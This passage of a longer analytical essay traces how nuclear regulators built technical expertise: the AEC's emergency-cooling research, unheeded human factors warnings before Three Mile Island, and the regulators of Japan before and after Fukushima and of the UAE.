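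Researchers at Oak Ridge also tested the metal cladding around the fuel, which manufacturers claimed would hold as long as the core stayed below 2,700°F (about 1,480°C). It became brittle after two minutes at 2,500°F, or thirty-five minutes at 1,950°F. If the cladding shattered, the core could collapse into a mass that water could not cool.

Price told the safeguards committee in March 1971 that his staff did not know where it stood. He asked a group of senior regulators, led by the nuclear engineer Stephen Hanauer, to investigate. Hanauer found that eight of the twelve researchers supporting the LOFT project in Idaho were about to lose their jobs for lack of money. The test team had also taken the model apart to build a better one and could not afford to reassemble it. Hanauer asked, "Where else are we in trouble and don't know it?"

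The AEC tried to keep the results quiet and at first did not even tell the Joint Committee. The *Washington Post* published them on its front page in May 1971. Three weeks later, before Hanauer's group had finished its work, the AEC issued interim rules that limited the cladding temperature in an accident to 2,300°F. Some of its own scientists doubted that the limit was low enough. In December the board considering an operating licence for the Indian Point II plant, north of New York City, announced that it did not have enough information to grant one.

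The AEC then held public hearings on emergency cooling from early 1972 into 1973, and its final rule lowered the limit to 2,200°F. Walker judges that the technical problems were solvable with time, money and effort, and points out that other tests had gone well. The AEC could also have ordered plants to run at lower power until it knew more. He thinks the agency harmed itself most by rushing to reassure the public before it understood the problem.

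### The end of the AEC

The dispute strengthened the case against combining promotion and regulation. In October 1971 the AEC's new chairman, James Schlesinger, told the nuclear industry that the agency would no longer fight the industry's battles and would act as a referee for the public. In 1974 Congress abolished the AEC. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection in January 1975, while a separate Energy Research and Development Administration took over weapons and reactor development. Congress also gave the NRC its own research office, so that its reviewers would no longer depend on the promoters of nuclear power for experiments. In 1963 James Ramey, then an AEC commissioner, had predicted an independent regulator within ten years, about a year sooner than it happened.

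### Foresight, or always a step behind?

The AEC can fairly be credited with seeing the need for reactor safety review very early. Its review committee was at work eight years before the first private applications, and the AEC did not wait for an accident to set it up. The slow growth of the full-time staff was less serious than it looks. The committee had to meet only about three times a year, so fourteen professional reviewers in 1947 would have had little to do. When the work came, the AEC built up its staff in about a year, and the committee could cover until then. On this evidence, the AEC handled the first wave of applications successfully, or very nearly so.

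The critics have a stronger case from about 1966. The AEC still waited for work to arrive before hiring people to do it. This now served it badly, partly because the work arrived much faster and partly because the White House would not pay for the staff. Of the four failures, this is the one in which an institution sees a need but does not build the capacity to meet it. The AEC's leaders share the blame with the budget office, since only 540 of their about 7,000 employees worked on regulation in 1971.

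Experiments were a bigger problem than recruiting reviewers, because an agency can hire a physicist from a university in a few months, but the AEC needed many years to build a test reactor, run it and interpret the results. Even on its 1967 schedule, LOFT would have produced its last results in September 1972, nine months after the Indian Point II board asked for better information. To have them in time, the AEC would have had to redirect the project towards emergency cooling before the rush of orders began. That would have taken foresight, since its experts still trusted the containment building. From 1967 onwards, though, the AEC knew what it needed to find out and spent less each year on finding it out than it had before.

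### The five dates

Design review and experimental knowledge of emergency cooling have such different histories that they need separate columns.

| | Design review | Emergency cooling experiments |
|---|---|---|
| First documented recognition | June 1947, by the AEC, for expert review; by April 1955, by its general manager, for a full-time staff | By autumn 1966, by the safeguards committee and the regulatory staff |
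| First specialist post or body | June 1947 (part-time committee); April 1955 (full-time staff) | The existing LOFT project, which the AEC redirected to emergency cooling in 1967 |
| Capacity matches workload | About 1956, until the surge of 1966 | Not before the AEC's abolition |
| Trigger | The AEC's own reactor plans in 1947; the 1954 Act and the first applications in 1955 | The failed tests of late 1970 and the publicity of May 1971 |
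| Later decline | From 1966, relative to the caseload, though staff numbers did not fall | From 1968, with lower spending and the loss of researchers |

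## Human factors expertise before and after Three Mile Island

During the dispute over emergency cooling, which was mostly about equipment, specialists in human factors were warning the AEC, and then the NRC, about the people who had to run that equipment. Human factors is the study of how people's abilities and limits should shape equipment, procedures and training. It grew out of military needs in the Second World War and spread through the aircraft and aerospace industries. A specialist might watch control room operators deal with a simulated fault, list what they need to know at each step, and check whether they can see that information from where they stand.

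The accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 made the warnings famous. Operators misread the initial fault for more than two hours, and the accident wrecked the reactor core. The NRC had no experienced human factors staff at the time or for several months afterwards, according to *Critical Human Factors Issues in Nuclear Power Regulation* (1982), which the Human Factors Society, the field's professional body, wrote for the NRC.

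### Five years of warnings

In 1972 a group of regulatory staff at the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) reviewed accidental releases of cooling water from boiling water reactors. Several recommendations in their report, *Evaluation of Incidents of Primary Coolant Release in Operating Boiling Water Reactors* (1972), concerned control room design and staffing, operators' training and procedures, and how plants learned from experience. That December Peter Morris, who had run reactor licensing during the surge in orders, sent the report to the utility Commonwealth Edison. He wrote that the director of regulation had considered the recommendations and that the regulatory staff were to implement them. The AEC and the NRC together started work on fewer than six of the recommendations. By 1979 they had carried out one, to commission another study.

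The study went to Sandia Laboratories, a weapons laboratory where Alan Swain worked on human reliability, the estimation of how often people make mistakes. In 1975 he examined the panels that controlled the emergency systems at the Zion plant in Illinois. He found deficiencies, noted that visits to other plants had revealed the same ones, and recommended changes to the panels, procedures and training. Some of the improvements were minor and cheap, but nobody had made or planned any of them by the time of the Three Mile Island accident four years later.

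The industry paid for the next review itself, through the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research arm, which hired Lockheed investigators with many years of experience in aerospace. They spent 16 months studying five representative control rooms that had recently gone into service. They worked through a checklist based on military standards, interviewed operators and trainers, watched operators at work, and analysed tasks, procedures and past errors. They wrote in 1976, in Lockheed Missiles and Space's *Human factors review of nuclear power plant control room design*, that their findings "paint a rather negative picture." Their list of what was needed began with a detailed set of human factors standards for the whole industry. A version of the review appeared in 1977 as *Human factors in the nuclear control room* in the journal *Nuclear Safety*, where any reactor engineer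 could have read it.

Also in 1977, the Aerospace Corporation reviewed 18 control rooms for the NRC and was just as critical. It recommended that the NRC write a guide to control-room design, analyse the reports of human error that plants were already sending in, and check whether training simulators could reproduce the faults operators would face under severe stress. The NRC did almost nothing about these recommendations before the accident.

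Senior people had come to similar conclusions. In March 1975 Stephen Hanauer, who had led the internal investigation of emergency cooling, wrote in a memo to an NRC commissioner that "Present designs do not make adequate provisions for the limitations of people." That October the NRC published a large study of reactor risks directed by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to its section on human reliability, the controls and displays in the plants examined generally departed from standards the military took for granted.

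### What the operators could see

At four in the morning on 28 March 1979, several water pumps stopped at the second of Three Mile Island's two reactors. The reactor shut itself down, and a relief valve opened to let off pressure from the pressuriser, a tank that keeps the reactor's water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. The valve should have closed within seconds, but it stuck open and cooling water began to escape through it. The operators could have stopped the leak at any time by closing a second valve, called a block valve, but they didn't close it until two hours and twenty-two minutes had passed.

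The NRC's *Human Factors* (1979), a draft by the staff of its special inquiry into the accident, attributes the delay largely to what the control room showed. A red light was supposed to indicate whether the relief valve was open, but it showed only whether the controls were sending the valve an electrical signal to open. The signal stopped about 13 seconds into the accident, the light went out, and the operators believed the valve had closed. The plant had added the light to make this fault visible after the relief valve failed open on 29 March 1978, almost exactly a year before the accident. A human factors specialist would have asked what an operator would conclude when the light went out, and the answer would have exposed the mistake.

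The emergency procedure listed two other signs of a stuck valve, and both were hard to read. Water escaping through the valve collected in a drain tank, but the tank's gauges were behind the control panel, a walk of about 50 feet, and did not record how the readings had changed. The pipe leading from the valve became hot. The operators saw temperatures as high as 285°F (about 140°C), but apparently thought a stuck valve would produce more than 500°F, when the real maximum was nearer 300°F. A valve had also been leaking for months, so they were used to high readings from both the tank and the pipe.

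The control room had more than 750 alarms, and nothing showed which were most urgent. About 100 went off in the first few minutes of the accident. The operators left the horn sounding for some time because, if they had acknowledged the alarms, they would have lost information about which had gone off and which had cleared. A year earlier, one operator had complained in writing that the alarm system was "so poorly designed that it contributes little" to working out what had gone wrong.

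The operators' training caused the other serious mistake. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were sending about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor. About two minutes into the accident the operators began to cut this back, and for most of the next hour and a half the net flow was only about 25 gallons a minute. They reduced the flow because the water level in the pressuriser was rising, and their instructors had warned them strongly against letting the pressuriser fill up. They had also learned that a high level there meant the reactor was full, but in this accident the level rose while the reactor was losing water. No instrument measured the water in the reactor vessel directly.

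Human factors specialists would very probably have caught the misleading light, the hidden gauges and the unsorted alarms, because earlier reviewers had found similar faults elsewhere. I am less confident about the pressuriser, because the plant's managers, the industry and the NRC all shared the operators' misunderstanding of how the water would behave, and a specialist in displays would have had to rely on what the reactor engineers said. Better panels also could not have repaired the leaking valve. *The Human Factor in Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Hanauer, 1982) lists eight human errors in the accident, three of which happened before it began, including the decision to keep running with the leak.

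### What the inquiries found

The special inquiry hired the Essex Corporation to find out how far the control room, procedures and training had caused the operators' errors. For *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (1980), Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues built a full-scale mock-up of the control panels from 280 photographs. The crew who had been on duty then walked through what they had done in the first 150 minutes of the accident.

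The evaluators counted 1,900 displays on the vertical panels, 503 of which a short operator standing at the front panels could not see. On the panels for the reactor's cooling water, the pressuriser and the steam system, the displays failed 91 percent of the human engineering criteria that applied to them, and the labels failed 68 percent. The operators had themselves made 800 changes to the labels. They spent only 5 percent of their training time on a simulator, although the evaluators considered simulator training the best way to learn to diagnose a fault. Yet the training programme complied fully with the government's standards.

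Malone and colleagues concluded that the errors came from poor equipment design, presentation of information, procedures and training, not from deficiencies in the operators. They also found that designers at two other plants, Calvert Cliffs and Oconee, had planned their panels around the operator and got better results. This shows that the nuclear industry could do such work at the time.

President Carter appointed his own inquiry two weeks after the accident, under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. The President's Commission on the Accident at TMI examined only that accident, not the whole industry. In October 1979 it concluded that the basic problems were "people-related", by which it meant the organisations that built, ran and regulated nuclear plants as well as the individuals in them. It recommended that utilities set up separate safety groups reporting to senior managers,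 that the industry have accredited training institutions, and that control rooms clearly display what operators need to know in an accident.

In January 1980, the NRC's special inquiry, directed by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, concluded that the main deficiencies in reactor safety "are not hardware problems, they are management problems", and that the NRC had virtually ignored operator training and human factors engineering. This criticism is more credible because the NRC had commissioned the inquiry and supplied its full-time technical staff.

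### Practice carried over from coal and oil

According to the National Research Council's *Human Factors Research and Nuclear Safety* (1988), the industry did so little after seven years of warnings mainly because utilities, manufacturers and engineering firms relied on conventional methods, many of which came from fossil-fuel power plants. Those methods had worked, and the industry assumed they would work equally well in nuclear plants. (The council is part of the US national academies and has no connection with the NRC.)

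The assumption was reasonable for much of the equipment, since a turbine runs on steam whatever the source of the heat, but much less so for the control room. When a coal plant shuts down, the fire goes out, and the operators can usually take their time working out what happened. A reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down, so its operators may have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault correctly within minutes.

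Utilities also had a commercial reason to model reactor control rooms on those of their fossil fuel plants. In the NRC staff paper *Human Reliability Study* (1976), a colleague of the author explains that utilities tended to make the two look alike so that they could move operators between them. At least one person at the NRC had therefore recorded the practice three years before the accident.

The lack of specialists was probably also one reason the warnings had no effect. The Aerospace Corporation recommended a guide to control-room design. Someone at the NRC would have had to write it, or at least judge a contractor's draft, but no one there had the background or was assigned to do it.

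### Fifty engineers and a research budget

The NRC reacted quickly to the accident. It had no human factors division at the time, but about a year later, in April 1980, it opened a Division of Human Factors Safety with about 50 professionals. All were engineers from other parts of the agency, and none had made a career in human factors.

The NRC did hire a senior human factors analyst for its research office soon afterwards, and in December 1980 it gave the Human Factors Society a contract to draw up a long-range plan. In November 1981 the NRC made a career specialist acting director of the division, but within a few weeks it reversed the decision and advertised for an engineering manager. The society complained that the NRC staff's March 1982 proposals did not require the agency to approve utilities' plans for reviewing their control rooms. It warned that little would improve if the same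 kind of engineers who had designed the rooms also reviewed them. The society represented people who stood to gain from such work, but its point about the division's staff was factual.

Spending on research rose much faster than the number of specialists:

| Year | NRC funding for human factors research |
|---|---|
| 1977 | $340,000 |
| 1978 | $345,000 |
| 1979 | $1 million |
| 1981 | $4 million |
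| 1982 | $5.5 million, or 2.2 percent of the NRC's research budget |
| 1986 | None |
| 1987 | Studies of human reliability only |

The NRC published its first long-range plan for human factors research in 1983 and ended the programme in 1985. The National Research Council could not establish exactly why, but it heard that federal spending was falling generally, that the NRC's managers were not convinced of the work's value, and that the results may have been less useful to regulators than hoped. Some NRC executives also assumed that the industry had solved its main human factors problems within five years of the accident.

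An agency should be able to close a programme that has done its job, but the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had no special attachment to human factors, did not think at the time that this one had. It wanted $2 million to $3 million a year for longer-range research, and argued that the NRC had to lead even if the industry did much of the work. The National Research Council also pointed to data from 1985 showing that people still contributed significantly to risk. The NRC began to draw up a new plan in June 1987, after a gap of two years. That is short for a budget, but the council noted that the NRC had also cut or postponed many longer projects midway, and it feared that researchers would regard the NRC's support as unreliable.

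### The industry's own institute

The utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979 in response to the accident. INPO sends experienced people, many of them from other utilities, to evaluate how a plant is run. It also accredits training programmes and shares lessons from incidents. It cannot withdraw a licence, but its members have a strong reason to press a careless owner to improve, since a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them.

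INPO started work quickly. By March 1980 it and another industry body had published an analysis of an incident at the Crystal River plant in Florida, and in December they published one on control rods that had failed to go fully into the core at Browns Ferry in Alabama. The President's Commission had criticised the industry for failing to learn from such incidents. By 1982 INPO was also analysing operators' jobs task by task, which is where human factors specialists normally begin.

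The evidence that INPO made plants safer is encouraging but indirect. American reactors had far fewer unplanned shutdowns in the 1990s than in the early 1980s. But over the same period the NRC changed its rules, and utilities improved their control rooms and bought more simulators, so nobody can say with much confidence how much of the improvement INPO caused. INPO does show that an industry can build expertise without waiting for its regulator, though in this case too the industry acted only after an accident.

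### Could anyone have picked out these warnings?

Hindsight bias makes the earlier reports striking to anyone who knows about the stuck valve. Hanauer admits that the analysts who criticised the plant after the accident were "using 20/20 hindsight". None of the warnings predicted this accident, and the NRC had many other concerns, including emergency cooling and a serious fire at Browns Ferry in 1975.

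Operator error did not clearly stand out in the incident counts available at the time either. The 1976 NRC staff paper reproduces a classification of problems reported in 1974. At pressurised water reactors, the type at Three Mile Island, operator error accounted for 18 percent of the problems and design error for 21 percent. At boiling water reactors, operator error came fourth, behind design error, maintenance error and equipment failure. A manager who ranked concerns by these figures would have started with design. But operator, maintenance and administrative errors together made up 48 percent of the problems at pressurised water reactors, so the same figures could have supported a large human factors programme.

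The staff paper also cautioned that changing a familiar control room layout could itself cause accidents. The Human Factors Society replied in 1982 that operators would soon learn a better layout, and that it had heard this objection only when the changes were expensive. In any case, the objection applied only to existing control rooms, so it gave the NRC no reason to do without specialists or a guide for new control rooms.

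These warnings still differed from an ordinary list of worries in three ways. They came from people with different employers and interests, including the industry's own research institute, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate. The reviewers also found that control rooms fell short of standards the armed forces already used, which required no forecast. Finally, acting on the warnings would have cost little. The NRC was paying the Aerospace Corporation $100,000 a year, some of Swain's improvements were minor, and the problem, unlike emergency cooling, did not call for a test reactor.

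An official in 1977 could therefore have known that control rooms had a real deficiency that was cheap to reduce, but not that it would cause the next major accident. The President's Commission later called an accident like Three Mile Island "eventually inevitable", but the earlier documents do not support so strong a claim. An outsider could have predicted with fair confidence that the NRC would not act, because by 1977 it had not acted on most of the 1972 recommendations for five years and still employed no human factors specialists.

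Nearly all of the lead time came from delay in deciding to act, not from a shortage of trained people. Aerospace and military contractors had been doing human factors work for decades, and the 1976 staff paper recommended hiring them, with nuclear consultants to help. A neighbouring field could have supplied experts almost at once, as happened with the Manhattan Project's first health physicists.

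### The five dates

Whether the need for human factors expertise was first recognized in 1972 or 1976 depends on what counts as recognition. The 1972 report identified poor control rooms and training, but the 1976 staff paper came closer to stating that the NRC needed a particular kind of expert.

| | Human factors in nuclear power |
|---|---|
| First documented recognition | 1972 for the problem, by the AEC's regulatory staff; March 1976 for the expertise, by the NRC's staff |
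| First specialist post or body | April 1980, the Division of Human Factors Safety, at first without a career specialist |
| Capacity matches workload | Not clearly reached before the cut of 1985, although research funding peaked in 1982 |
| Trigger | The accident of March 1979 |
| Later decline | 1985, when the NRC ended its research programme; it began a new plan in June 1987 |

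## Nuclear regulators in Japan and the United Arab Emirates

The US Atomic Energy Commission had to work out for itself what a nuclear regulator needs. Japan, which reorganised its nuclear regulation in 2001, and the United Arab Emirates, which decided to build reactors in 2008, could learn this from other countries. The United States had split the commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, in 1974, and reports on the accidents at Three Mile Island and, in 1986, at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine were available. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty that Japan soon joined, requires each member to give its regulator adequate authority, competence and staff, and to keep it effectively separate from anyone who promotes nuclear energy.

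Both governments therefore knew what kind of expertise they needed. Japan still lacked much of it in March 2011, when three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The Emirates had a working regulator more than ten years before their first reactor started.

### Authority in one body, knowledge in another

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) opened in January 2001 inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012), its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, traces this arrangement to the oil shocks of the 1970s, after which government and business adopted nuclear power as a national goal and left its regulation to the bureaucracy promoting it.

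NISA's officials were mostly ministry employees, who usually changed jobs every two or three years. This rotation can stop officials from getting too close to the companies they oversee, and it produces managers who know the whole ministry, but it suits reactor safety badly. If reviewers need several years to become competent and leave after two or three, an agency never builds up capacity, however many people it hires. Nobuaki Terasaka, who ran NISA in March 2011, had studied economics and came from a post dealing with commerce and distribution. He later testified that he left the prime minister's office on the first day of the accident because he thought someone with a technical background should be there instead.

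NISA relied on a separate body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), for technical work. The government created JNES in 2003, after the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned Fukushima Daiichi, admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years. JNES carried out inspections and checked companies' safety calculations, but it could not order a company to do anything. NISA could give orders, but it often lacked the expertise to judge when they were needed.

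The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, reviewed this system in 2007. It concluded that NISA was in practice independent of the ministry's energy agency, and suggested only that the law could make this clearer. The IAEA was far more critical in its 2015 report on the Fukushima accident. It found that several Japanese bodies had shared responsibility for safety, that it was not fully clear which of them could issue binding instructions without delay, and that the inspection programme was too rigid to pick up new problems.

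### The tsunami warnings

The earthquake of 11 March 2011 cut Fukushima Daiichi off from the electricity grid. The three running reactors shut down automatically, and diesel generators started up to power the cooling systems. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high swept over the site, which stood 10 metres above sea level, and flooded most of the generators, along with switchboards and batteries. Without cooling, all three cores melted over the next few days. Hydrogen explosions wrecked several reactor buildings, and more than 150,000 people left their homes.

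NISA had received several warnings. In 2002 the government's earthquake research body wrote that a tsunami earthquake could strike anywhere along the ocean trench off north-eastern Japan, including off Fukushima. NISA asked TEPCO to calculate the effect on its plant, but dropped the request after TEPCO's staff objected. The Diet's commission found that by 2006 both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity. NISA also knew that TEPCO had not prepared for this, but gave it no specific instructions. In 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura told one of NISA's expert panels that TEPCO had neglected a huge tsunami that struck the same coast in the year 869, but NISA still did not require new defences.

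In 2008 TEPCO's engineers applied the 2002 forecast to the plant and calculated that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 metres. Managers asked a committee of civil engineers to study the method further. TEPCO gave NISA the figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

The official estimate at the time, based on a method the civil engineers had published, was about 6 metres. Seismologists disagreed about the 2002 forecast, and it was not absurd for an official to believe the lower figure. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state did not owe damages. The real tsunami was much larger than forecast and came from a different direction, so a sea wall built to the forecast would probably not have stopped it. One of the four judges dissented, arguing that the government could also have required watertight rooms for the electrical equipment. The dissent seems right about the engineering,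 because a sealed room or a generator on higher ground protects against a wave from any direction.

NISA could have acted without knowing which tsunami forecast was correct. It needed someone who could see that the consequences of being wrong were enormous and that the cheaper defences were worth having regardless, and who could order TEPCO to install them. Okamura and other specialists already sat on NISA's panels, but NISA didn't act on their expertise.

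### What the Diet's commission concluded

Kurokawa calls the accident a disaster that "could and should have been foreseen and prevented." Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident* reports that the commission held 900 hours of hearings and described NISA's relationship with TEPCO as "regulatory capture", meaning that the regulator had come to serve the company it was supposed to oversee. The commission thought, plausibly, that a lack of expertise was one cause.

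The commission also found that NISA resisted ideas from abroad. After the September 2001 attacks, the US regulator ordered nuclear plants to prepare to keep their reactors cool even if an explosion or fire destroyed a large part of the site. NISA learned of these measures but did not pass them on to TEPCO. The commission thought TEPCO might have prevented the accident by adopting them.

In his preface Kurokawa blames Japanese culture, including "our reluctance to question authority". This explanation is hard to test, and it fits poorly with the fact that Japan set up a much more independent regulator eighteen months after the accident, though its culture had not changed first. The commission's formal conclusion, extracted in beSpacific's *Report*, is more useful because it attributes the root causes to organisational and regulatory systems rather than to any individual's competence.

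### The Nuclear Regulation Authority

Japan abolished NISA in September 2012 and replaced it with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), an independent commission of five members with its own staff. In March 2014 the NRA absorbed JNES. This raised the NRA's staff from about 500 to about 1,000 and put knowledge and authority in the same organisation.

The law that created the NRA also bars its staff from transferring to government bodies that promote nuclear power, with limited exceptions during the first five years. Officials call this the no-return rule. It keeps staff from worrying about annoying an industry ministry they expect to go back to, and it gives them a reason to stay long enough to learn the job.

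An IAEA team reviewed the new regulator, the NRA, in January 2016. According to Claims Journal (2016), the team found that the NRA had shown the independence and transparency that its predecessor lacked, but urged it to make its inspectors more competent. Fox News' *Japan to raise nuke safety check competency per IAEA review* reports that the United States had 1,000 inspectors with two years of training, while Japan had 150 staff who took a two-week course. The NRA promised to nearly double their number and to send some of them to the United States to train. The law also had to change, because it gave inspectors too little freedom to decide what to look at and when. Nuclear Engineering International reported that an IAEA team returned in January 2020 and found that Japan had strengthened its inspections.

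Independence therefore came quickly, but competence in inspection took several more years. A legislature can make a regulator independent by passing an act, but inspectors still need two years of training.

### Staffing in 2025 and 2026

The NRA had 1,064 employees in 2025, according to *The Nuclear Regulation Authority should implement strict regulations to ensure its independence* (2026), a statement by CNIC, a citizens' group critical of nuclear power. The ages of the staff are more worrying than the total, which looks healthy. The NRA set out the ages for its commissioners on 2 September 2026 in a draft personnel strategy, *原子力規制委員会人事戦略の策定* (2026).

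| | Staff | Aged 50 or over | In their twenties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 178 | 122 (69 percent) | 9 |
| Review of applications | 203 | 78 (38 percent) | 36 |

About 70 percent of all employees aged 40 or over at Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) joined as experienced recruits. Hiring such people is the fastest way to build capacity, but they tend to be of similar age and to retire at about the same time. Replacements are getting scarcer. The NRA hired 41 experienced people for review and inspection in the three financial years from 2013, but only 14 in the three from 2024, the last of which was still under way. Roughly 180 people applied each year for experienced posts, but only 16 percent of them wanted to work in review or inspection. The NRA fears losing its knowledge of reactor physics, nuclear fuel and how equipment withstands earthquakes.

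The 178 inspection staff are also not many more than the 150 in 2016, although the two counts may not cover exactly the same jobs.

The IAEA reviewed the NRA again in early 2026 and made 24 recommendations. One was that the NRA draw up a comprehensive plan for securing enough competent staff. Another was that the government make it easier for NRA staff to move between jobs and for the NRA to attract and develop experienced people. The NRA now intends to examine the problems that the no-return rule causes, while keeping its independence. Specialists may well hesitate to join a regulator if doing so closes off a large part of the civil service to them.

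CNIC worries about staff moving in the other direction. It found that private companies have lent the NRA considerably more people since 2012, and that some come from companies the NRA regulates and work in its licensing departments. These people are not allowed to handle matters that involve their own employer, and CNIC accepts that they are a small share of the staff, but it still considers the practice improper. The IAEA's and CNIC's concerns are both reasonable. The NRA could probably address some of the IAEA's by exchanging staff with universities, research institutes and foreign regulators, since none of them needs a licence for a Japanese reactor.

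Meanwhile, politicians want faster decisions. In June 2026 a ruling-party panel proposed that the NRA streamline its rules, match its scrutiny more closely to risk, leave longer intervals between some inspections and look into using AI, according to JAIF, the nuclear industry's forum. Matching scrutiny to risk could free up reviewers, and the IAEA has recommended it too. But the NRA needs its experienced staff to decide which risks are small enough to check less often, and those staff are about to retire.

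A recent case also shows how much any regulator depends on honest applicants. In February 2025 the NRA learned of misconduct at Chubu Electric's Hamaoka plant from an informant, rather than from its own reviewers. It investigated while protecting the informant's identity, and the company disclosed the misconduct itself on 5 January 2026, according to the Nuclear Regulation Authority's annual evaluation of its work, *令和７年度原子力規制委員会年度業務計画の達成状況の評価及び次年度の取組の方向性* (2026). The old system had treated informants far worse. After one reported TEPCO's falsified records in 2000, officials passed his name to the company.

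### The Milestones method

The Emirates began with no power reactors, no nuclear regulator and a published list of what they would need. The IAEA had issued the list in 2007, and the current edition is the IAEA's *Milestones in the Development of a National Infrastructure for Nuclear Power* (2024). It covers 19 subjects, from the electricity grid to radioactive waste, and divides the work into three phases:

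- In the first phase, the government studies what a nuclear programme would commit it to and what that would cost. The phase ends when the country can make an informed decision.
- In the second, it passes the laws, sets up the regulator and prepares the organisation that will own the plant. The phase ends when the country is ready to invite bids or negotiate a contract.
- In the third, the owner builds the plant while the regulator reviews the design, inspects the construction and decides on the licences. The phase ends when the country is ready to operate its first reactor.

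A milestone is a set of finished tasks, not a date, and a country is supposed to complete each set before it moves on. In the IAEA's experience, the whole process takes at least 10 to 15 years for a large plant. By the end of the second phase, the regulator should be able to carry out all its licensing and inspection duties, although the IAEA accepts that the regulator may need a lot of help from consultants and from a foreign regulator that has licensed a similar plant.

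The method addresses two of the ways a country can end up without experts. It lists the kinds of expertise a government will need, so nobody has to foresee them. It also ties the training of regulators to the construction schedule, so a government can work backwards from the date it will need them. But it can't make a government follow the steps in order, and it has much less influence over what happens to the regulator after the first reactor starts.

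The IAEA's evidence for the method is still limited, because only two newcomer countries that had used it were running reactors by 2024. The IAEA also has a statutory mission to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy. It presents the guide as expert opinion, not as a consensus of its members.

### How the Emirates built a regulator

The Emirati government published its nuclear policy in April 2008 and set up the Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation (FANR) by law in September 2009. That December, when FANR was three months old, the state-owned Emirates Nuclear Energy Corporation chose a South Korean consortium to build four identical reactors at Barakah, on the coast west of Abu Dhabi. The Emirates had therefore greatly compressed the recommended sequence, since such a new regulator could hardly have been ready for all its duties before the bids came in.

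They made up for it by hiring experienced people. FANR's first director general, William Travers, had been the senior manager of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff, and many of his reviewers were foreigners too. When the corporation applied for a construction licence in December 2010, FANR could also draw on the South Korean regulator's review of the plant that served as the model for Barakah. It granted the licence for the first two reactors in July 2012.

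A team of thirteen senior regulators from twelve countries inspected the new system in December 2011. Their findings, in the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United Arab Emirates* (2011), were mostly favourable. FANR had no legal link to any body that promoted nuclear power, and its chairman reported to a ministry that was not responsible for energy policy. Its inspectors could enter a site at any time. Its managers persuaded the team that they would put safety first even if this delayed the reactors. But the Emirates had no finished policy on radioactive waste and no arrangements for dealing with abandoned radiation sources. The team also advised FANR to consider targets for developing Emirati staff who could ensure safety in the long term.

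FANR ran scholarships and a programme for trainee engineers, described in the UAE Government's *Emirati Nuclear Experts leading UAE's future nuclear energy*. Press reports of FANR's own figures show its progress in building an Emirati workforce: Gulf News' *Emiratis make up majority of nuclear regulator’s workforce* for 2016, Emirates 24/7 for 2018, Trends MENA's *Emiratis make up 74% of Federal Authority for Nuclear Regulation workforce* for 2022, and Rasheed's *76% of UAE’s nuclear regulation workforce comprises Emiratis* for early 2025.

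| Year | FANR's staff | Emirati share | Foreign staff, calculated from the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 62 percent | – |
| 2018 | 241 | 66 percent | About 82 |
| 2022 | 248 | 74 percent | About 64 |
| Early 2025 | 254 | 76 percent | About 61 |

These shares include secretaries and accountants, so they could rise without any Emirati taking over a reviewer's job. Aletihad's *UAE met nuclear non-proliferation obligations, 78% of inspectors UAE nationals* (2026) reports that 78 percent of FANR's nuclear inspectors were Emirati by February 2026, which is better evidence that Emiratis are moving into technical jobs. The number of foreign staff fell by only about three between 2022 and early 2025. Some of those who remain probably hold the most specialised posts, which take longest to fill locally. FANR's director general in 2026, Christer Viktorsson, also came from abroad.

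The first reactor at Barakah was due to start supplying electricity in 2017. FANR licensed it in February 2020, and it started up that August, twelve years after the nuclear policy. One important reason for the delay was that the operating company, rather than the regulator, was short of expertise and needed more time to train its staff. The shortage cost the Emirates money but did not compromise safety.

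### Can other countries copy the Emirates?

Money helped the Emirates. They could pay senior American and European regulators enough to move to Abu Dhabi, and could afford to leave an almost finished reactor idle while its operators trained. Few countries could do either. But a lack of money doesn't explain why Japan staffed its regulator with officials who moved on every few years, since it was one of the richest countries in the world at the time.

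FANR also has a much easier job. It oversees four identical new reactors on one site, and another country had already reviewed the design. NISA was responsible for more than fifty reactors of different types and ages, and the NRA also has to deal with the wreckage at Fukushima. A regulator in FANR's position needs fewer specialists and can learn from each reactor before it licenses the next. So the Emirati case is weak evidence of how a regulator would cope with dozens of unfamiliar designs at once, which was the AEC's problem in the late 1960s.

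FANR's success was real, though it depended partly on foreign experts, just as the Manhattan Project's depended partly on borrowed physicists. These experts were available only because the United States, South Korea and European countries had spent decades developing them. The first country to use a technology cannot hire such experts from abroad, and newcomers that all start at the same time would have to compete for the same people.

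The lack of public scrutiny is the main obstacle to judging whether FANR is as good as it looks. Japan's failures are well known because the Diet appointed an independent commission, courts heard lawsuits, and groups such as CNIC publish criticism. The Emirates have no comparable parliament or free press, and most of the evidence about FANR comes from FANR itself or from IAEA teams that the government invited. An IAEA team called FANR's independence "high and satisfactory" in 2011, but another had approved of NISA's independence four years before the Fukushima accident. FANR had qualified staff in place when it had to make its decisions, but nobody outside the country can yet say with much confidence whether it would close a reactor against the government's wishes if it had to.

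The best evidence that institutions matter comes from comparing Japan before and after 2012. The country kept the same wealth and reactors and many of the same engineers, but its regulator became more independent and, after a few years, better at inspection. The accident also gave the NRA public support that NISA never had, so the new structure may not explain all of the improvement.

### The five dates

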